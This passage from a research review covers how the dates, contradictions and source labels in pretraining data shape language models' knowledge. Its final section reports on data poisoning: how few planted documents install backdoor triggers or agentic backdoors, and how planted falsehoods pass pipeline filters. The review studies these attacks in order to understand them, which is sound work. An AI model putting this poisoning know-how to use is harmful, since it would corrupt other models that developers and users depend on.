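### Varying the date of the training text

Training models on text from different periods gives more direct evidence. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reported an early experiment in 2023, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. The models did worse when their pretraining text and the test text came from different periods. Finetuning, which is further training on examples of the task, did not make up for the mismatch.

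Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web corpora, the longest of which covers 2013 to 2025. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of the mismatch is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

In all three corpora, this drop in performance grew smoothly with the number of years between the training and test text. It was larger for models trained on older text and tested on newer text than for the reverse.

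The date of pretraining text affects a model's behaviour, but only partly because facts become outdated. Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites in corpora built from it doubled or tripled. Pages also became longer, and text that looks machine-written became more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A model trained on pages from 2013 would therefore be worse at predicting pages from 2024 even if no facts had changed.

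In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) updated a model month by month through 114 Common Crawl dumps from May 2013 to July 2024. Their main models had 3 billion parameters and saw 440 billion tokens, 110 billion from the first dump and about 3 billion at each later step. In some runs, they replayed older text by drawing part of each month's tokens from earlier dumps. They compared every result with the loss of a model trained from scratch on all the dumps.

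Without replay, the models did worse on earlier months, with an average loss 0.082 above the comparison model's. The difference disappeared when half of each month's tokens came from earlier dumps and the learning rate also fell from month to month. On general web text, models trained this way roughly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years, which used 2.6 times as much compute.

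Old text did not help everywhere, though. The table shows the extra loss on text from the latest month each model had reached, so lower is better:

| Test text | No replay | Half of tokens from older dumps | Equal share for every dump so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 |
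| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 |

Older dumps made the models worse at predicting documentation for PyTorch, a software library that was released in 2016 and changes quickly. They helped with documentation for NumPy, which dates from 1995, and with mathematics, where a ten-year-old explanation is usually still correct. These differences are many times the spread between repeated runs, but they don't isolate the harm from old text, because every replayed token also takes the place of a new one. When all dumps get equal shares, the last dump supplies less than 1 per cent of its own month's tokens.

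Li and colleagues also found a delay that supports *Dated Data*. Even without replay, models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best only years after training on that month's crawl, as one would expect if new crawls contain many older copies of pages. The researchers chose not to deduplicate across months because that could delete an updated page on which only a few important facts had changed.

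### Training order and date labels

Developers normally shuffle their training text. Researchers still know little about how well the resulting models connect facts with dates, as Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*. One early remedy was to attach a date to each training text. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that models trained this way could learn new facts in a thirtieth of the steps needed to retrain from scratch, without losing older ones.

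Zhao and Zhu tested the effects of record order and dates separately. They invented biographies of 25,000 people for their smallest model, and of more people for the larger ones. Each person had 1,000 records spread over 2000 to 2024, in which details such as the employer changed. At each size (110, 350 and 682 million parameters), they trained models on the same records, shuffled or in date order, and with or without the year.

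Models trained on records in date order gave the most recent facts and soon forgot earlier ones. Models trained on shuffled records with dates answered well for every year. The researchers then taught each model changes to single facts and counted the training steps until the new answer became more probable than the old one. Models trained in date order needed 27 to 58 per cent fewer steps than models trained on shuffled records. The largest models trained on records without dates needed 49 steps if the records were in date order and 118 if they were shuffled.

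Only the arrangement that shuffled the older records and kept the recent ones in date order did well both on questions about a stated past year and on undated questions about the present. The model trained on shuffled records with dates had learned the facts of each year, but it did not reliably give the latest fact when the question had no date. It seems to have learned both the old and current answers and given the wrong one, although undated questions were also unfamiliar in form because every record in its training began with a year.

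A short phase of further training had a similar effect on Gemma-2-9B, an existing model from Google. When questions didn't specify a year, its accuracy on current facts rose from 42 to 98 per cent. Much of that gain may come from seeing the facts again. The effect of order is clearer from a comparison with shuffled training. A model trained on the same records in shuffled order needed 1.8 times as many steps to learn a change.

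Real web text would be harder to sort by date. The biographies state their dates, while a crawl date shows only when a program fetched the page. If a developer sorted Common Crawl by crawl date, the 2016 copies of Wikipedia in a 2023 dump would count as recent.

*TiMoE* (2025) describes a different design, with a separate expert model for each period of training text. For a question about a given date, the system combines all the experts whose training text is no later than that date. This keeps out later information, but a question about today uses every expert, including the oldest, so the system also has to give the recent ones more weight.

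### Outdated answers and invented ones

A model can get a changed fact wrong without giving an outdated answer. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, put 3,511 questions to each of six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, asking who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organisation or owned a company in a given year. The reference answers came from Wikidata, a public database that records when each person took and left a post.

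The researchers count a fact as changed if the answer at the model's training cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026. They classify a wrong answer as stale recall if it was already out of date at the cutoff. For example, when asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama 2 answered Thomas Tuchel, who had left before its cutoff in September 2022. Other wrong answers were still correct at the cutoff, such as Llama 2's answer that Tom Wolf governs Pennsylvania in 2024. An answer that matches nobody in the recorded history counts as a confabulation, or invented answer.

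| Model | Cutoff | Left before the cutoff (stale recall) | In office at the cutoff | Matches nobody (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | September 2022 | 190 | 165 | 864 |
| Mistral 7B | September 2023 | 58 | 46 | 395 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 76 | 81 | 332 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | June 2024 | 18 | 19 | 226 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 71 | 56 | 135 |
| Gemma 2 2B | June 2024 | 41 | 29 | 187 |

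Across the six models, 72 per cent of these wrong answers match no name in the Wikidata records. Elbadry and colleagues warn that some may be correct names that Wikidata lacks or spells differently. But the models also gave many made-up answers about facts that had not changed, so the main problem is that small models have learned little about football coaches and company chairs.

In 396 of the outdated answers, the model named the person in office at its cutoff, which is the best it could do without newer text. In the other 454, it named someone who had already left office by then. A later cutoff would not necessarily correct those answers, because the model had failed to learn or use newer facts from before its current cutoff. Older text may have outnumbered newer text, or the dates may have been missing, but these counts are not enough to tell which.

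Elbadry and colleagues also examined the models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes between reading the question and producing the answer. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell changed facts from unchanged ones using these numbers. On facts kept out of its training, the probe gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 80% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. Methods based on the model's confidence or on signs of truthfulness averaged only 49% to 56%, so low confidence is a poor warning of an outdated answer.

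The probe probably detects signs that a fact was likely to change, because the hidden states can't contain news that the model never read. A formula based only on how often a post had changed hands before the cutoff scored 0.71, while the probe scored 0.91 on the same questions, so the probe uses more than the rate of change. It scored 0.95 on the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in the Dolma corpus and 0.78 on the quarter with the fewest. This fits the idea that dates in training text help, although facts with many dated mentions are also better known.

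To check that the signal depends on the model, the researchers gave the same questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs. When the holder of a post had changed between the two cutoffs, the probe for the older model gave the higher score at least 97 per cent of the time. However, some pairs had almost 1,000 such questions, which is more than the test set (a fifth of the data) contained, so the comparison probably includes facts used to train the probes.

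A second probe separated stale recall from invented answers, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99, so the two kinds of error differ inside the model even though they look alike to a user. The evidence that old and new names compete is weaker. When the researchers shifted the hidden states in a certain direction, the outdated name's score fell in all five models tested, and the current name's score rose strongly in Gemma 2 9B. Removing that direction changed few or no answers in the three models with reported results, so the models may not normally use it.

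The first probe could help a system decide which answers to look up. In a simulation that checked a fifth of the answers, the probe found 63 per cent of the outdated ones, compared with 45 per cent for a measure of the model's uncertainty. Web search does not remove the problem, because it can return old pages. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, found that a single outdated document in the prompt overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. Such a document affects only the current answer, not the model's parameters.

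### Outdated answer keys

The tests themselves can be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a benchmark from 2023 whose answer key names China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

One study took questions whose answers can change over time from five popular benchmarks and compared the answer keys with answers from the web in July 2025. Between 24 and 64 per cent of the keys no longer matched. When eight models were tested, the keys marked a current answer as wrong on 8 to 24 per cent of these questions, depending on the model and benchmark.

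The figure of 64 per cent for BoolQ is hard to believe, because the questions are yes-or-no and random guessing would match the answer key half the time. Errors in the automatic search or comparison must explain part of it. In a manual check, the search results supported only about 90 per cent of the answers. The figures for the other four benchmarks, 24 to 37 per cent, are more plausible.

BoolQ also supplies a passage with each question, and these passages make models more likely to give outdated answers. Qwen2.5-7B matched the current answer more often than the answer key by 2.7 percentage points when given only the question, but matched the key more often by 12.2 points when also given the passage.

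Outdated answer keys could reverse the result of an ablation. Suppose a developer removes old copies of Wikipedia pages from a corpus, and the new model gives current answers where the previous one gave answers from 2019. The new model would score lower on a benchmark from 2019, and the developer might put the old pages back. To avoid this, experimenters need either questions that state a year or recently checked keys. Scores for each year are also more informative than one average. Thomas and colleagues found that a model's score on the latest year's questions predicted its score on the next year's with about a third less error than its average over all earlier years did.

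## Contradictory records and missing source labels

Some contradictions in a corpus arise because a fact changed over time, but many do not. The two rows for John Smith give the birth dates 12.02.70 and 12.12.70, and at most one can be right. A company that merges such rows usually keeps the most common value, the value from its most trusted source, or the newest value. Next-token training applies none of these rules, although the model's answers can resemble a majority vote.

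### What training does with two birth dates

Suppose ten web pages give Smith's birth date, seven of them in February and three in December, and nothing else in the text separates the two groups. As with misspellings and old opening hours, the model minimises its average loss by matching these frequencies, which gives a loss of 0.61 at the month. A model that gave February a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39, because its loss on each December page would be 4.6. Training therefore penalises the model for being nearly certain of one month, even the correct one.

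The program that turns the model's probabilities into text later chooses a single answer. If it always takes the most likely token, the answer is always February, as it would be in a majority vote. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, three answers in ten will be December. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes the same two outcomes for models trained on conflicting text.

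Majority voting counts every copy of a page as a separate vote. If six of the seven February pages are copies of the seventh, deduplication leaves one page for February and three for December, so December becomes the majority. The other two repair rules need information that plain text often lacks about where each page came from and when someone wrote it.

This calculation treats the birth date as an isolated fact. A model might still favour correct answers if they follow a pattern it can learn from other examples.

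### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appears twice in the corpus, once with a correct worked solution and once with an error. In one version of the corpus, a program creates the errors by altering a step at random, so 6x + 15 − 4x may become 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another version, every incorrect solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

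Earlier work on contradictory data usually compared the correct answer with one wrong answer and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher probability. Krestnikov shows that this comparison favours the truth whenever the wrong answers can take many forms. If a model gives the correct solution half the probability and splits the other half evenly among twelve errors, each error gets about 4 per cent. The correct solution is then twelve times as likely as any one error, even though the model gives the errors the same total probability as the correct solution.

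To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)).

A model that only reproduces the training frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take. The table shows averages over four seeds, with the older pairwise measure for comparison:

| Model size | Scattered errors: pairs won by the correct answer | Scattered errors: share of the correct answer | Consistent false rule: share of the correct answer |
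| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest model gives the correct answer more probability than scattered errors, and its share is 9 points above an even split. On the pairwise measure, it is 37 points above. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the smallest still gave about a third of the probability to wrong strings it had never seen, while the largest gave them almost none. The smaller models' low shares for the correct answer therefore don't mean that they prefer errors.

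The correct answer has no advantage at any size when the false answers follow a consistent rule. The shares are slightly below 50 per cent because the false solutions are a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to get higher probabilities. On problems with solutions of equal length, the shares range from 46.7 to 49.3 per cent.

In a second corpus, each text contained either a correct or a wrong solution, and the two were not deliberately paired. The preference for correct solutions over scattered errors appeared at 12 million parameters in this corpus and reached 59.4 per cent at 86 million, so the result for the largest model does not depend on one corpus. The result also held with four different random errors for each correct solution. A model that copied the frequencies would give the correct one 20 per cent, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36 per cent.

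The frequency of errors matters most when the errors agree with each other. The smallest model ranked the false answer above the correct one in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did. The pairwise measure is fair here because each problem has only one possible false answer.

### The compression explanation

Krestnikov's paper takes its title from a link between prediction and compression. A program can use a model's predictions to compress a text, and the lower the model's loss, the fewer bits it needs. One rule of algebra covers thousands of correct solutions, whereas each random error has to be stored separately. A false rule is about as short as the true one, which would explain why models don't filter it out.

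If this were the mechanism, a false rule that takes more bits to describe should lose more probability to the truth. Krestnikov reported evidence of this kind in the first version of the paper but withdraws it in the current one. In one experiment, the errors in the corpus came from several competing false rules instead of one. Adding a second false rule only split the wrong answers into two forms, which raised the pairwise score from 47 to 79 per cent but left the correct answer's share at 48 per cent.

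Another experiment used a false rule that adds a number from a fixed table to a product, with between 1 and 64 entries in the table. In the 86-million-parameter models, the correct answer's share was 55.6 per cent with one entry and 51.3 per cent with 64, so a longer rule did not increase it. The one-entry result is an exception to the main finding, because the correct answer came out ahead even though the false rule is perfectly consistent. The rule changes only the first multiplication in a solution, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation for the difference. Compression may explain the results, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

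### When a model can predict the error

What did move the share was whether the model could work out which error was coming. In a further set of experiments, Krestnikov scored every model against the same kind of error family, with about 17 possible wrong answers per problem, and changed only how the corpus picked one of them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, so the model could learn to look it up. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. The models had up to 3.08 billion parameters, and the test problems were new to them:

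| How the corpus chose each wrong answer | Share of the correct answer, 474 million parameters | Share of the correct answer, 3.08 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 54.9% | 56.6% |
| From the sum of all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| From the sum of three last digits | 48.8% | not tested |
| From the sum of two last digits | 49.2% | not tested |
| From one last digit | 43.4% | 43.7% |
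| One false rule for everything | 49.9% | 49.3% |
| No wrong answers | 97.2% | 99.0% |

A rule that determines the error from the sum of all the numbers is as strict as one that uses a single last digit, but the models never learned it, and the result matches that for random errors. An error therefore counts as regular only if the model can learn the rule behind it.

A share of 43 per cent does not prove that the model prefers the false answer. When Krestnikov compared the correct answer with only the wrong answer that the digit selects, the correct one still held 65 per cent at 474 million parameters. The rest of the probability went to other wrong answers, so these models may simply be less sure of the arithmetic. The corpora also contained different problems, because choosing errors at random changed which problems the program generated next.

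The advantage over random errors is modest and may depend on the model's design. On new problems, a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters gave the correct answer 51.2 per cent of the time, while a model with 418 million parameters and the newer Qwen3 design did so 56.8 per cent of the time. All of these models are small by commercial standards and were trained on a narrow kind of mathematics.

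### Contradictions in ordinary text

These results fit the earlier rule that irregular errors mostly average out while models learn regular ones. Evidence from natural text supports the claim about regular errors better than the claim about irregular ones. Krestnikov replaced names in 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and trained models on an equal mix of original and altered text. The models favoured the true paragraph in only 46 to 49 per cent of pairs. They thus favoured a consistent falsehood about as often as the truth in real prose too, which matters for anyone who deliberately plants false documents.

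Irregular substitutions are much harder to test. When a program replaces each name with a random one, thousands of false versions are possible, and the pairwise measure favours the true one almost every time. Adding up the probabilities of all the false versions fails as well, because even a model trained on unaltered Wikipedia assigned less than 6 per cent of the probability to the correct name among about 2,800 alternatives. The best support for dilution in ordinary text is still the noise experiment by Ru and colleagues, in which the loss kept falling as training continued, even with 20 per cent random tokens. However, that experiment did not test competition between true and false statements, because random tokens do not form statements.

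Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, looked for competing facts inside a model. They invented 2,000 people and wrote Wikipedia-style biographies for them. Half the people had two biographies that differed in one detail, such as the university they attended. The researchers further trained four existing models on these texts, then trained a second copy of each without the contradictory biographies.

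Pham and colleagues used the logit lens to read off what a model would predict if it stopped at each of its layers. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two copies became steadily more certain up to layer 40. After that, the copy without contradictions kept moving towards one answer, while the other copy's uncertainty rose towards 1. If they measured uncertainty in bits, a value of 1 means an even split between two answers, which is what the frequency calculation predicts. The other three models behaved similarly.

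The evidence is less clear for real people and events. When Pham and colleagues replaced the output of one layer in the conflicted GPT-2 XL with the output from its clean copy, the answer changed in 21 per cent of cases for the invented people, but in only 9 per cent for real facts. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a way to detect such conflicts without examining the model's internals, by measuring how much its answers to one question differ in meaning. Pham and colleagues report that the earlier study behind this work found models less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones.

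Models can also use clues in the text around a claim. According to Pham and colleagues' summary of *Formality Is Favored* (2024), models trained on conflicting information leaned towards formal, well-written text with fewer spelling mistakes. This preference resembles the trusted-source rule, but it depends on how well a page is written rather than how reliable its source is, so it can favour a well-edited page that is wrong.

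Nearby statements can also indicate whether a statement is true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true statements from false ones, because this lowered its loss on the statements that followed. Experiments on ordinary pretrained models showed a similar pattern.

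This limits what overall counts can predict. If three pages in ten give the wrong date and those pages also contain many other mistakes, a model can give the wrong date after a string of errors and the right one elsewhere. A short question with no surrounding text gives the model much less context for choosing between the two dates.

### The missing source column

When a company merges two customer tables, it can keep a column that records where each row came from. Crawlers also record every page's address, but most pretraining pipelines discard it before training, which leaves every document with a missing value for its source.

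Suppose that half the pages about Smith come from a civil registry that gives the right month 95 per cent of the time, and half from a gossip site that gives it 45 per cent of the time. Without source labels, the model learns the average, which is 70 per cent. With labels, the lowest possible loss on the month falls from 0.61 to 0.44, and the model can answer with 95 per cent accuracy when a question names the registry. Labels don't help if both sites make the same mistakes equally often.

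An older experiment, in the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models* by Allen-Zhu and Li, shows that labels can also affect how much a model learns. One eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies of invented people, each seen 100 times. The other seven eighths consisted of junk biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so the model hardly ever saw the same person twice. These were junk only in that the model could not usefully learn them.

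Allen-Zhu and Li measured how many bits of knowledge per parameter the model stored from the useful biographies. Adding the junk cut this by a factor of up to 20, even though they trained for eight times as long so that the model saw the useful text just as often. The drop therefore did not happen because junk replaced useful text. Repeating the useful biographies more often made the drop smaller, to a factor of 3 at 300 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000.

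Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special token at the start of every useful biography. At 100 appearances, junk now reduced the amount of knowledge the model stored by a factor of 2 instead of 20. At 300 appearances, the model stored as much as it had at 100 appearances without junk. It learned from training alone that the token marked useful text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that a web domain such as wikipedia.org could serve the same purpose in a real corpus.

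When the junk instead covered only 1,000 people, repeatedly, it did no harm to the useful facts. This is compatible with the rule that irregular errors are milder, because the two experiments measure different things. When one question has many unrelated wrong answers, each appears less often and is less likely to displace the right answer. Many unrelated facts about other people, however, take up model capacity and training that could otherwise go to the useful facts.

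Real web pages are unlikely to show such large effects. The useful and useless biographies looked the same, so the model needed a label to tell them apart, but a page of product codes is easy to recognise without one. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that the number of facts a model learns from a small, dense source inside a larger corpus can jump as the source's share of the text or the size of the model increases. A factor measured in one mixture may therefore not apply to another.

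### Tests of source labels on web text

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, by Gao and colleagues, reported the first large test with real addresses. For the first 90 per cent of training, they placed each page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. They removed the labels for the last 10 per cent so that the model would also work without them. The model never had to predict the labels.

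A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7 without labels. Without labels, the model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so labelling cut the data required by a third. Gao and colleagues found gains at four model sizes up to 8 billion parameters and on three different corpora, but ran each condition only once. Held-out loss did not improve. Without the final unlabelled phase, the average fell to 50.3, so a model can depend on labels that its users won't supply.

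Replacing every domain with a random string worked just as well. The benefit therefore can't depend on the reputation of a name like Wikipedia, and must come from marking which pages come from the same site. Real names still affected results when added to prompts. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 with no label, 60.9 when the question followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6 when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

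Later tests found smaller or less reliable benefits. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with labels identifying the grammar that generated each sentence. Given the first five tokens of a sentence and no label, models trained without labels completed it grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while those trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, the figures were 82 and 83 per cent. The models trained with labels had apparently not learned to infer the grammar from a few tokens, because the labels already identified it, but longer prompts made up for this.

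Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, repeated the method from the first test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. The average score was 46.7 both with and without the method, and they suggest that differences in the data, model or testing software may explain why it didn't help. Mixing labelled and unlabelled pages throughout training, with full web addresses instead of domains, raised the average to 47.8, and the model matched the ordinary one's final score after 60 billion tokens. But this gain appeared when each prompt included five worked examples. Without examples, the two models scored 46.9 and 46.7, which fits the finding about short prompts.

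Members of the same group then tried more kinds of label. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, report these averages over nine benchmarks:

| Label in front of each page | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 |
| Quality score, finer scale | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, from a list of 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, in free wording | 47.3 |
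| Five new tokens with no content | 47.1 |

Only detailed labels helped, and combining the address with the finer quality score gave no lasting improvement over an unlabelled model. In the last row, five tokens that carry no information about the source produced 40 per cent of the gain from the full address, so some of that gain may not come from identifying the source. A full address also often contains a short summary of the page, so part of its benefit may come from the topic. The researchers ran three seeds only for the settings that beat the baseline, which makes differences of half a point hard to trust.

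Some developers of large models have adopted labels anyway. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 11 billion active parameters whose training examples began with their content type, language, subject area and source. The model was first trained to predict both the labels and the text, and at a later stage only the text.

None of these averages measures whether labels help a model choose between conflicting claims. TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, comes closest. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, labels raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2 to 38.5, but stricter filtering or more training text raised it to 37.8 without labels.

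A more direct test used questions whose answers differ between countries, such as when the school year starts. The correct answers contradict each other only when the country is missing. In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models on 42 billion tokens of English-language news, with or without each article's address, country and continent. They then asked each of 1,700 questions twice, naming a different country each time, and counted how often the model answered correctly for both countries.

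| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without labels | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| With labels | 7.8% | 24.1% |

Labels in the training text added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one. Model size mattered much more, since the larger model did far better than the smaller one even without labels. Part of the small gain from labels could be chance, because Mukherjee and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer options, not over separately trained models. Models trained without labels could still use the country named in the prompt, but when the prompt named no country, no model could switch answers.

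Source names can influence how a model chooses between conflicting claims in a prompt, even if its developers did not set out to teach this. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting passages. The models favoured claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference.

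## False statements planted in small numbers

When two pages contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but comparing pages does not reveal a false statement that no other page disputes. The database equivalent is a false or invalid tuple, a well-formed row that describes nothing real. For example, a row for an invented employee can have a unique number, an existing department and an ordinary salary. The row breaks no rule in the schema, so finding the error requires checking whether the employee exists.

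A pretraining pipeline has even less to check statements against, because most of its filters test the form of a page. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) expected planted falsehoods to pass most filters, since they are ordinary English without stray markup. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later tested this in a simulation using Dolma 3's filters, reported in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. About 5.5 per cent of pages with planted text passed, compared with 7.2 per cent of the same kind of page with its original text. Rewriting the pages with a language model removed planted nonsense but kept about two thirds of the planted claims.

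Accidental falsehoods tend to vary, which weakens the effect of each one, while a planted falsehood is the same every time and is often the only text on its subject. Krestnikov's models gave a consistent error about as much probability as the truth when both were equally common, so a planted claim that no other text contradicts should receive even more.

### A trigger planted with 250 documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the largest test of how few planted documents are enough to change a model's behaviour. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents scattered at random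 through the text. These documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a rare trigger phrase. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination with three seeds, which made 72 models.

The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output by more than 50. It failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training.

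The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the planted share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016 per cent. In the smallest model's usual training text, the same documents made up 0.0035 per cent, about 22 times as much, yet the results were similar.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour when they trained a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German. Success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had been trained on, regardless of how much clean text came between them. The model needed more examples when many were in the same batch, perhaps because the number of separate updates matters too.

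Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant because a model needs no knowledge or skill to produce it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a harder behaviour, an action by a model working as an agent. It survived later training when the planted text made up 0.1 per cent of their 100-billion-token corpus, or about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents contained. In the largest model, the success rate stayed above zero at 0.0005 per cent, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the size of the 250 documents. A rate above zero doesn't mean that the behaviour is reliable, so harder behaviours may still need more text than gibberish does.

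### Why the count matters for a trigger and the share for a disputed claim

As with misspellings and birth dates, the best prediction matches the frequencies in the training text. Suppose f planted documents continue a phrase in one way and t other documents continue it differently. The best probability for the planted continuation is

f / (f + t).

If nobody else uses the phrase, t is zero and the probability is 1, however large the corpus. Clean text can't lower this probability because it never contains the phrase. Training on clean text can only weaken the link the model has learned, through later updates and weight decay. The model still needs enough examples to learn the link, which would explain why 100 documents failed.

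A false claim should behave differently when much correct text contradicts it. If 1,000 pages give the right answer to a question and 250 give the same wrong one, the best probability to assign to the wrong answer is 20 per cent. A similar corpus ten times the size would have about 10,000 correct pages, so the same 250 false ones would bring the probability to only 2.4 per cent. The number of false pages would have to grow in proportion to the corpus to keep the probability at 20 per cent. But if only three pages give the right answer, 250 false ones far outnumber them, and the claim works almost like a trigger.

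Even for triggers, the number of planted examples needed is not always constant. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) reports a fine-tuning experiment that taught models to answer in German when a prompt involved the name Michael. With 100,000 clean examples, an 8-billion-parameter model learned this from 500 planted examples but not from 400. With 500, adding more clean examples weakened the effect once a batch contained less than one planted example on average. With 1,500, the effect held up even among 400,000 clean examples. Clean text can also help the attack, perhaps by teaching the model when not to switch languages. Without clean text, a smaller model needed about 50,000 planted examples to respond only to the right prompts, but 2,500 planted examples among 97,500 clean ones produced the behaviour 92 per cent of the time.

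The result also seems to conflict with Hubble, where models memorised less when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Souly and colleagues mostly enlarged the model along with the corpus, and larger models learn more from each example, which may cancel some of the dilution. Commercial corpora now exceed 10 trillion tokens, about 40 times the largest one tested, so assuming that the count stays constant at that scale is an extrapolation.

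Average performance follows the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C · ε^a.

If the amount of corrupted text stays fixed while the corpus grows tenfold, Δ falls by a factor of 10^a. For a smooth loss near its minimum, a should be 2, because small movements away from the minimum barely change the loss. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training length.

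### How far experiments confirm the effect of competition

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements about 52 well-established facts, such as the capital of France, and varied the proportion of false statements. When 10 per cent of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5 to 9 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent of cases when half the statements were false, and to above 55 per cent when at least 90 per cent were false. The paper's abstract gives the last figure for any proportion of false statements from 50 per cent upwards, but the detailed results contradict this.

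Roughly 25 to 35 per cent of the answers matched neither option. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models gave the two answers at fairly similar rates, which is close to what the frequency calculation predicts. Every run had the same length, so more false statements also meant fewer true ones. The experiment is good evidence that the balance matters, but it can't separate the effect of the number of false statements from the effect of their share.

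Graf and colleagues provide indirect evidence that the share of planted text in pretraining data matters, not just the amount. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on data that included planted text favouring one of two rival companies. The models' preference for that company grew with the planted share. At a fixed share, the preference before any fine-tuning was roughly the same at every model size, although the largest model was trained on 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. If only the number of planted tokens mattered, the largest model should have shown a stronger preference, unless the smaller ones were already close to the maximum.

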